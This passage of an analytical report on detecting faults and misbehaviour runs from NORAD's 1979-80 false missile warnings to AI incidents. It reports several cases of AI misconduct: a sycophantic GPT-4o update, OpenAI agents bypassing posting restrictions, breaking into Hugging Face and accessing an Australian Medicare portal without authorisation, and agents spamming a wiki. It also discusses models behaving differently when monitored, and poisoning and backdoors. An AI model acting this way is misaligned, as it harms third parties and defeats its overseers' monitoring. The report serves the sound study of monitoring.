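| 24 | He upgrades it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
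| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's screen cleared for a while after the first order, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft.

On the afternoon of 6 June, another false warning showed 2,000 missiles on SAC's screen, and the crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. This time the duty officers held a conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC still took 17 minutes from the first false display to end its alert.

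The accounts disagree about why the Pentagon upgraded the conference on 3 June. Brown's memo suggests that it was to get NORAD's assessment. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, although the upgrade brought in senior commanders. In Budura's chronology, NORAD had already judged the data false by then. The accounts also disagree about when the Pacific Command's aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater say that it was after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura puts it a few minutes before the formal report.

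*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June as well. This is probably a mistake, because neither Hart and Goldwater nor *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that afternoon, lists one for that day.

The bigger disagreement is about how dangerous these events were. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. GAO's auditors wrote that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right about what happened in June, since starting an engine falls far short of launching a weapon. Their judgement is a weaker guide to what the same fault might have led to in a crisis.

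### What gave the fault away

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The best evidence was that no sensor had detected anything. According to the Department of Defense memo, the boards displayed the sensor readings along with the computer's output, so the officers could compare them at a glance. A real attack would have produced heat that the satellites could see and, some minutes later, objects that the radars could track. The designers had combined two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects so that each could independently check the other.

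The numbers also did not fit a real attack. They changed erratically, and at one point on 3 June the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of them already landed. Less than half an hour had passed since the first sign of a launch, so missiles from the Soviet Union could hardly have arrived, and nobody had reported an explosion.

Finally, the four posts' screens showed different things. When the system worked properly, all four posts had the same data, so a real attack should have appeared on all their screens. The disagreement revealed the fault and also helped to locate it. NORAD's screens were clear, so the analysis was probably sound, and something must have gone wrong between its computers and the other posts.

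Hart and Goldwater note, however, that NORAD had no way of knowing what it was sending to everyone else. Its officers could tell SAC that the sensors were clear, but they couldn't see the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen. One later repair was a display at NORAD that showed the outgoing messages. An organisation that monitors an AI system at the model's output can have the same blind spot if what users see differs from that output.

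Recognising the false alarm took much less time than ending the incident. In a second memo to Carter, *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) said that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes, but the conference on 3 June ended only after 32 minutes. Hart and Goldwater describe "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong but were still looking for the source.

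### Why the fault came back

After 3 June, NORAD's engineers analysed recordings of the data and installed what Budura calls a software trap. They also set the computers up exactly as they had been that night, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. They reproduced the error on 6 June, but the equipment was still connected to SAC and the Pentagon.

The trap should have recognised a repeat of the error and stopped the false data from going out. Brown told Carter that it did not identify the error immediately, but he didn't say why. One likely reason is that the new error looked different, since a program written to catch a known error can easily miss a variant. According to Hart and Goldwater, the 2s appeared at random in different parts of the message and at different posts. On 3 June they first appeared at SAC as two submarine-launched missiles, and on 6 June as 2,000 land-based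 ones.

The permanent repairs didn't depend on what the error looked like. NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. It also introduced a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the codes differ, the message has almost certainly changed on the way. The check would catch a false 6 or 9,000 as well as a false 2,000, as long as the sender calculates the code before the faulty step. NORAD also stopped using blank attack reports to test its lines, so that a damaged test message could no longer pass for a warning.

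Investigators took longer to identify the faulty component. They blamed a 46-cent chip, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, Brown reported in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark next to that sentence. The diagnosis was probably right, but it rested partly on eliminating other explanations, even though the engineers had the hardware to examine.

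### Why the bomber crews started their engines twice

SAC alerted its crews on 6 June, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings, because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack, however doubtful. Brown explained the reason to Carter. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. It now kept them on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them, so the crews had to get ready before anyone could be sure that a warning was real.

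A simple calculation supports this rule. Suppose that failing to alert the crews during a real attack is a million times as bad as alerting them unnecessarily. Alerting them is then justified whenever the probability of an attack is above one in a million. An officer who was 99.99% sure that the warning was false could still be right to order the engines started.

The calculation depends on the alert doing little harm, which may not be true. In 1980, journalists asked US officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and react to it. The official who answered gave no assurance that they wouldn't. Frequent false alerts also lead people to ignore warnings, which Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent.

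After 6 June, SAC changed the rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This should have prevented a third alert of the same kind, though it would have caused some delay in a real attack.

### Thousands of conferences and no attacks

False indications were routine, though most never got as far as the bomber crews. Hart and Goldwater give the number of missile display conferences:

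| | Routine | To evaluate a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about 12, and conferences about possible threats rose from 1.5 a week to 2.7. Hart and Goldwater don't explain the increase. The totals could reflect more Soviet launches, more changes to the sensors (which also led to routine conferences), or more caution among officers after a bad scare in November 1979.

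All the routine conferences followed either something a sensor had detected or a change in the sensors' set-up. Computers and communications equipment produced false data much less often. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, or about once every 650 conferences at the 1979 rate. But nobody had kept records before June 1980, so the officers on duty had no reliable base rate for the kind of fault they were facing.

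Only four warnings in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and each had a different cause.

| Date | What the system indicated | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A launch from a submarine | A radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data had got into the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might reach North America | Soviet forces had fired four missiles in training, one on an unusual course |
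| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A chip had failed |

In the October and March cases, the sensors had detected real objects, so checking the sensors could not resolve the warnings as quickly as it did in June. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call in October. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. In March, the area that one missile might have reached included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The warning system had correctly detected a launch, and the only question was where the missile was going.

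The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that false alerts could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The March launch came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had happened on the same night, the sensors would have detected the launch, removing the best reason to dismiss the numbers on the screens.

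No conference in those 18 months concerned a real attack, so analysts can use the records to measure how often such a system raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack. Operators can test for missed attacks only by simulating them, and a simulated attack caused the most convincing false alarm, in November 1979.

### When the false data looked real

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this warning was harder to dismiss than earlier false ones because someone had written the data to look like an attack designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

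The false warning lacked two of the signs that later exposed the faulty chip. Its pattern was logical, and NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all saw the same information because the simulated data had entered NORAD's computers before the system distributed its results. Although a fault at the end of a pipeline is likely to affect users differently, one near the beginning can mislead them all in the same way. Matching screens are therefore poor evidence that a warning is real if they all depend on the same computer.

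The sensors still showed no attack. Wright reports that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing, and that low political tension also made people sceptical. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. However, they had good reason to say so afterwards, and the forces reacted more strongly than they would in June. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts of the wider alert differ. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes a low-level alert at missile bases.

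Wright repeats a common explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had made the error.

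As a precaution, NORAD then got a $16 million test centre to keep testing separate from the live system. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of money. The centre was not ready in June 1980, when the engineers tried to reproduce the chip's error on live equipment and the test sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

### Five missiles in 1983

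The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

In Petrov's case the sensors were wrong, as they had been in 1960, when a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of missiles. A check on the computers or the messages might have found nothing, because both could have processed the false detection correctly. Only a different kind of sensor could have helped. Soviet ground radars would have detected real missiles only after the missiles rose above the horizon, so Petrov had to decide before the best evidence was available.

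Petrov later said in interviews that five missiles were too few for a first strike and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Both were reasonable grounds for doubt, but the first assumes that an enemy would attack in the expected way, and five real missiles would have looked the same on his screen. He turned out to be right, which shows that a person can stop a false alarm, but one case doesn't show how often people in his position would be right.

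### AI in military decision support

Armed forces now use AI to produce recommendations as well as warnings. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets and ranks possible courses of action. They say that US forces have moved from experiments towards wider operational use, most recently in Iran, and that Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover such systems, because a person still authorises the use of force.

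Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that these systems already use narrow AI for support work such as monitoring and detection. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include the rule-based programs that identify missile launches, and the 1980 system might qualify under that definition.

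Shanahan is more worried about indirect influence. An AI system might summarise intelligence for a conventional operation, and that summary might later shape a nuclear decision made by people who don't know AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Without that disclosure, someone who noticed an odd assessment wouldn't know which model to check.

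Pathfinder, a system that Mishra and Reiner describe, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture for NORAD. This has a clear benefit, because operators could miss threats when the data were kept in separate systems. But in June 1980 the officers recognised the fault by comparing the processed numbers with the sensors' own readings, which they could not have done with only the combined picture. It would be sensible to keep some of the original readings on display, particularly from sensors of different kinds.

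Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the ways decision support could fail. An adversary might poison the training data, feed the system false sensor readings, or plant a backdoor. A system can also fail without an attacker. It might learn to recommend targets that are easy to confirm instead of important ones, or play down the likely harm to civilians because its operators want to hear that a strike is acceptable. Researchers have found that language models in simulated nuclear crises tend to recommend escalation when time is short.

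This evidence comes from experiments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that such failures could plausibly affect military operations, but they give no failure rate from actual use. Their memo is therefore useful for identifying what might go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. The people who might know the rate have reason to keep it secret, because an adversary could use a published weakness to decide where to attack.

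### Monitoring recommendations in a war

An output monitor for such a system could track the number of recommended targets, their types, the stated confidence and the estimates of civilian harm. Some of the listed failures would show up in these figures if they began after the baseline period. For example, a drift towards easy targets should change the mix of types. If the system had recommended too many easy targets from the start, the baseline would include that bias and the monitor would not detect it.

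A good baseline is hard to find because war changes quickly. The number of recommendations can triple in a day when an offensive begins. Earlier weeks are then a poor guide to what is normal, and a baseline from training exercises may be worse, since people wrote the scenarios.

Commanders may also never learn whether a building they struck was what the system said it was, and they are even less likely to learn about targets it failed to recommend. Suppose investigators can establish the truth about two recommendations a week, and the share of correct ones falls from 90% to 80%. They would need about 80 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the decline with a test at the 5% level. Collecting those cases would take 40 weeks, and the campaign might end before then.

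Operators' reactions could substitute for correct answers, because a rise in rejected recommendations would suggest a problem. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, which grows stronger under time pressure. If analysts reject five of every 100 recommendations in a quiet week and again in a hectic one, the system may be just as good as before, or it may have become much worse without the analysts having time to notice.

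The enemy also changes its behaviour on purpose. Suppose a system that usually recommends 50 targets a day starts to recommend 25. The enemy may have withdrawn half its vehicles, learned to hide them from the sensors, or tampered with the model so that it ignores them. The first is good news and the other two are dangerous, but all three produce the same count. An independent source, such as intercepted radio traffic, could show that the vehicles are still there, but not whether the enemy had hidden them from the sensors or tampered with the model. The enemy may also be sending false radio traffic.

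An adversary could also exploit false alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the errors of June 1980 so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An enemy might cause a few harmless alarms so that operators demand more confirmation before acting, as SAC did after 6 June, and then attack during the extra delay. Shanahan expects adversaries to use AI similarly, for instance by producing fake statements from leaders or disinformation that distorts the indicators that strategic warning depends on.

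Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon buy only systems it can monitor, with logs and readable records of the model's reasoning, and test them in realistic simulations. Logs would help investigators reconstruct what a system had recommended and on what data, which took weeks in 1980. The benefit of reasoning records is less certain, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for faithful records but don't explain how a buyer would verify this.

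## Case reports: chatbots and AI agents that changed or misbehaved in service

Companies that sell chatbots have more reason than armed forces to explain their failures in public, because millions of customers may already have seen the faulty answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each published such an account in 2025. The companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. But only the companies know what their internal checks showed, so there is no better source on why those checks failed.

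### An update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained and that the model encouraged one user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

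OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Several checks before the launch had missed the problem, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's test questions, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results and launched it.

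The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on users' approval, and many people approve of flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. Ratings used this way can rise even if the answers don't improve, so they are a poor way to monitor the training. An output monitor that tracked these ratings would probably have shown an improvement.

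ChatGPT had enough traffic for OpenAI to detect a rise in fawning answers quickly, but someone would first have had to decide to count them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If each of them sent only one message a week and the update raised the share of fawning answers from 5% to 6%, the simple formula for the detection delay gives about half a minute, even with a false-alarm interval of a year.

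OpenAI knew when it had installed the update, so it could identify the update as the cause fairly easily. It is less clear which part was responsible. The update combined the new training signal with changes to the model's memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI describes no experiment that removed one change at a time.

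### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs in the software that runs the models (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or reversal |
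|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | 4 September, after 30 days |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September, after 8 days |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 or 26 August | The most probable word sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

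The routing fault was hard to notice because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If users complained about 1% of normal answers and 10% of answers from the wrong servers, the fault would raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.07%, which could easily be lost in normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went there, which would raise the complaint rate to 2.4% on the same assumptions. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with the routine traffic change.

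Tracking complaints separately for each type of server would have helped a lot. By the simple formula, about 100 misrouted requests should be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 10%, with an average of one false alarm per million cases.

Users' reports also seemed to contradict one another. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

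Anthropic's benchmarks and its trial releases to small groups missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A hash of the weights would have kept matching because the weights hadn't changed. If operators had sent 150 probe inputs in separate sessions while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, there would have been a 70% chance of at least one probe reaching a wrong server, but one slightly worse answer would hardly have stood out. The statistical audits that outsiders run on served models would have had the same difficulty at that stage.

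The word-selection fault was the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning debugging tools on or off could make the error appear or disappear. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers, believing they had solved the underlying problem, removed the workaround. They eventually reproduced the error, but never on Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change as a precaution, so part of the diagnosis was inferred, as it was with NORAD's suspect chip.

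Anthropic wrote the postmortem after it knew the answers, which can make an investigation look tidier than it was. That makes its incident log from the time, *Model output quality* (2025), useful. In the log, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and announced ten minutes later that it had identified the root causes.

### An unauthorised instruction

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI gave no explanation until late the next day.

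In the statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a specific response on a political topic. *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the change circumvented the company's review process. If xAI's account is accurate, someone with inside access compromised Grok, but the only public evidence for this is the company's own account.

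Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) also describes a similar earlier change, in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that described Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had altered the instructions without approval.

Anyone could see that something was wrong when a question about baseball produced an answer about South Africa. An instruction that slanted only the answers to questions about South African politics would have been much harder to spot, because users would have had to compare many answers. Comparing a hash of the live instructions with the record of authorised changes would have revealed either kind of tampering immediately. The comparison would have to run on a system that people who edit the instructions can't alter.

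xAI instead promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks on changes to them, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss. Publication lets outsiders read the official instructions, but they can't confirm that the live system uses them. The same limitation applies to the algorithm code that X has published.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions an automated alarm that led it to the problem, and xAI's promise of a human team suggests that its alarms hadn't been enough. Users of all three companies' systems could see the answers and complain, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions that no user sees.

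### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions and published the results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite restrictions that should have blocked outside access.

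Programming agents routinely share code on GitHub, so someone who saw only that action might not notice a problem. To recognise the mistake, a monitor also has to know the earlier instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so such mistakes are more likely in the tasks that give a reviewer the most to read.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model appears to be getting around a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false.

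Checking each action separately would also produce many false alarms in long sessions, for the same reason that a daily test does over a year. A monitor that retests the whole sequence after every step has the same problem, so it needs a sequential method like the one Sadhuka and colleagues designed for agents.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and that the ones they missed were not severe. The model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the reruns may have contained no misbehaviour to catch. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test can't show how well they would detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

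The initial version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often, and says the change didn't weaken the protection. Outsiders can't check that claim without the rates of false alarms and missed incidents before and after the adjustment.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion happened between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models.

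Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Scientific American reports that the company's own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible.

OpenAI's August technical report explains how it linked the attack to its own agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI therefore identified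 its agents as the likely source partly by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who likewise say that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier incidents. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in a way OpenAI hadn't intended and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, there was another alarm after the agents' activity made a server unavailable. The staff found that the server had been taken over, so they shut it down and restricted the agents' access. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

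At least two alarms worked, and the staff correctly traced the first to a test, but they wrongly concluded that the test could safely continue. Models in a cybersecurity test are meant to attack things, so the baseline already includes a lot of suspicious activity, and an attack on the wrong target can look like part of the test. A better baseline would record which systems the agents were allowed to reach. Contact with any other system would then be unusual, however aggressive the test.

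OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, because its earlier monitoring of this kind focused on internal programming work rather than research tests. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the new monitor. More alarms alone wouldn't have been enough, given what happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

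Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published an analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period, so their analysis does not independently check how OpenAI handled those alarms.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The answer to such a question could look ordinary even if the agent wasn't authorised to access the data behind it.

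Nobody noticed the incident until OpenAI found it in a review of billions of earlier runs, which followed the discovery about Hugging Face. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents presented to the Australian parliament. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for public tip-offs. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

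The delay in each incident depends on where one starts and stops counting.

| Incident | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 9 |
| Hugging Face | From the alarm of 27 June to OpenAI's discovery | 23 |
| Medicare portal | From the access to OpenAI's internal record | up to 55 |
| Medicare portal | From the access to OpenAI's email | 83 |

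The 55 days in the Australian case mainly reflect when OpenAI began to search its records, so comparing them with the 9 days in the Hugging Face case doesn't show how fast its monitoring worked. The attack on Hugging Face involved many thousands of actions, and the victim detected it and announced it publicly. The access in Australia was much smaller, and neither side's monitoring led anyone to it. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI might not have searched its records, and the Medicare access might still be unknown.

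OpenAI's description of the Australian incident also changed. In an email of 10 September, it said that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A News reports that by the end of the month the company was saying that the model had accessed some. OpenAI has maintained that it found no evidence of access to patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and said that it should have handled its response better. A company's early account can be wrong without any intention to deceive, because the investigation isn't finished.

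### Changes that nobody noticed

Case reports can only describe changes that someone noticed, and it can take an outsider to recognise what those changes mean. On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site. A human moderator noticed nine days later, on 2 June, and removed the posts as spam, according to a timeline by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The public had no explanation until about three months later, in early September, when Fortune (2026) reported that a group of independent researchers had attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents.

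Case reports cover only the changes people noticed, so they make changes look more obvious than they are. Suppose companies' systems undergo 100 harmful changes, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and people notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 known cases, 18 (69%) would be obvious. Someone who read only the case reports might conclude that most changes are easy to see and that users are very good at catching them.

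Published detection delays are too short for a similar reason. If ten incidents happen in June, and people discover five after a month and the other five after a year, the true average delay is six and a half months. An average calculated in October would be one month, because five of the incidents would still be unknown.

Companies also don't publish everything they notice. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Failures that millions of people saw, or that affected another organisation, are harder to keep quiet than faults that engineers found and repaired internally. And if a surge in alerts reflects a real increase in threats, there is no failure to explain, so nobody writes a postmortem. Case reports therefore can't provide the base rates analysts need to judge how likely a new alarm is to come from an update, a fault or a compromise.

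A company can reduce the bias by examining a random sample of its records, including sessions that raised no alarm. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no violation, they can be 95% sure that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains a violation that they would recognise. Among a billion sessions, that still allows for almost a million such sessions. To find rare violations, a company has to search far more records automatically, and an automatic search finds only what it was designed to detect.

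Companies can also plant harmless changes without telling the people who run the monitor. If the monitor catches 40 out of 50, it probably misses about a fifth of changes like those. No collection of published incidents can provide this miss rate, but the rate applies only to the kinds of change that someone thought to plant.

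## Surveys of practitioners and official guidance

Unlike case reports, surveys and workshops also reach people whose systems have never made the news. NIST, the US standards agency, gathered such views for NIST AI 800-4, a report it published in March 2026. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies.

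### Baselines, thresholds and missing plans

Participants asked how to set a baseline, and whether anyone had set one for the systems under discussion. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", or limits on how far a measure may move before somebody has to review or correct the system. Statistics alone can't supply these, because someone has to decide how many false alarms the staff can handle and how large a change matters.

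Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how faster intervention by operators affects drift monitoring. The second question matters because intervention can hide drift. If engineers raise the report-screening system's cut-off whenever its escalation rate passes 3%, the rate will never stay above 3% for long, however much the reports change. A monitor of such a system should track the cut-off as well as the rate.

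Participants also complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Rao and colleagues support this complaint by quoting Dolin and colleagues, so the two works shouldn't count as independent evidence on this point.

Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier that the NIST report lists under security alone. A model might behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't. This would weaken one of the checks on the cause of an alarm, the 150 probe inputs, because a model that recognised them could answer them as before while changing its other answers. Operators can make recognition harder by using old live reports as probes and mixing them into normal traffic. The NIST report cites warnings and questions about deception but gives no count of cases, so it is little help in estimating how often this happens in service.

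Perhaps the most practical complaint came from one participant, who found it "unclear" what the plan is "for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked who could act on a finding. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026 illustrates the problem, because the staff on duty traced it to a test and let the test continue. A plan could be short, naming the person who checks the release record, the person who can pause the system, and the time they have to decide.

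Investigators may also lack the evidence they need. Participants said that logs were scattered across different parts of a system and that they couldn't see how outside suppliers handled their data. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. An operator who plans to ask a supplier for logs after an alarm should therefore arrange access beforehand.

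### What a collection of remarks can establish

The workshops show that some people who work with deployed systems face these problems, and open discussion can bring up difficulties that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire. But the workshops can't show how common a problem is, because participants didn't all answer the same questions about their own systems. Ten remarks about drift could come from ten organisations or from one person. A question about how to detect drift doesn't mean that no method exists, since the person asking may not know of one.

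The participants were not a random sample either. NIST invited only people with insight into monitoring to the two smaller workshops, which probably left out organisations that don't monitor their systems at all. A survey of 200 randomly chosen operators would give a usable estimate for all operators. If 30% of those surveyed had no plan for an anomaly, the true share would probably be between 24% and 36%.

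The records are also rough because the staff took notes and kept chat logs instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only nearly word for word. Two reviewers sorted the remarks into categories, but the report doesn't give their rate of agreement. It lists attendance as more than 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

In the report, the subject of how people and AI systems work together made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that this could mean researchers have neglected it. This comparison needs particular care because they counted individual remarks from the workshops but whole papers from the literature. A lively discussion could add 20 to the workshop count, while a paper entirely about the subject would add one to the literature count.

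The workshops and the literature search had ended by June 2025, before the faults in Claude and the agent intrusions of 2026. Practitioners might well rank agents higher today.

### Alarm fatigue and deference to the machine

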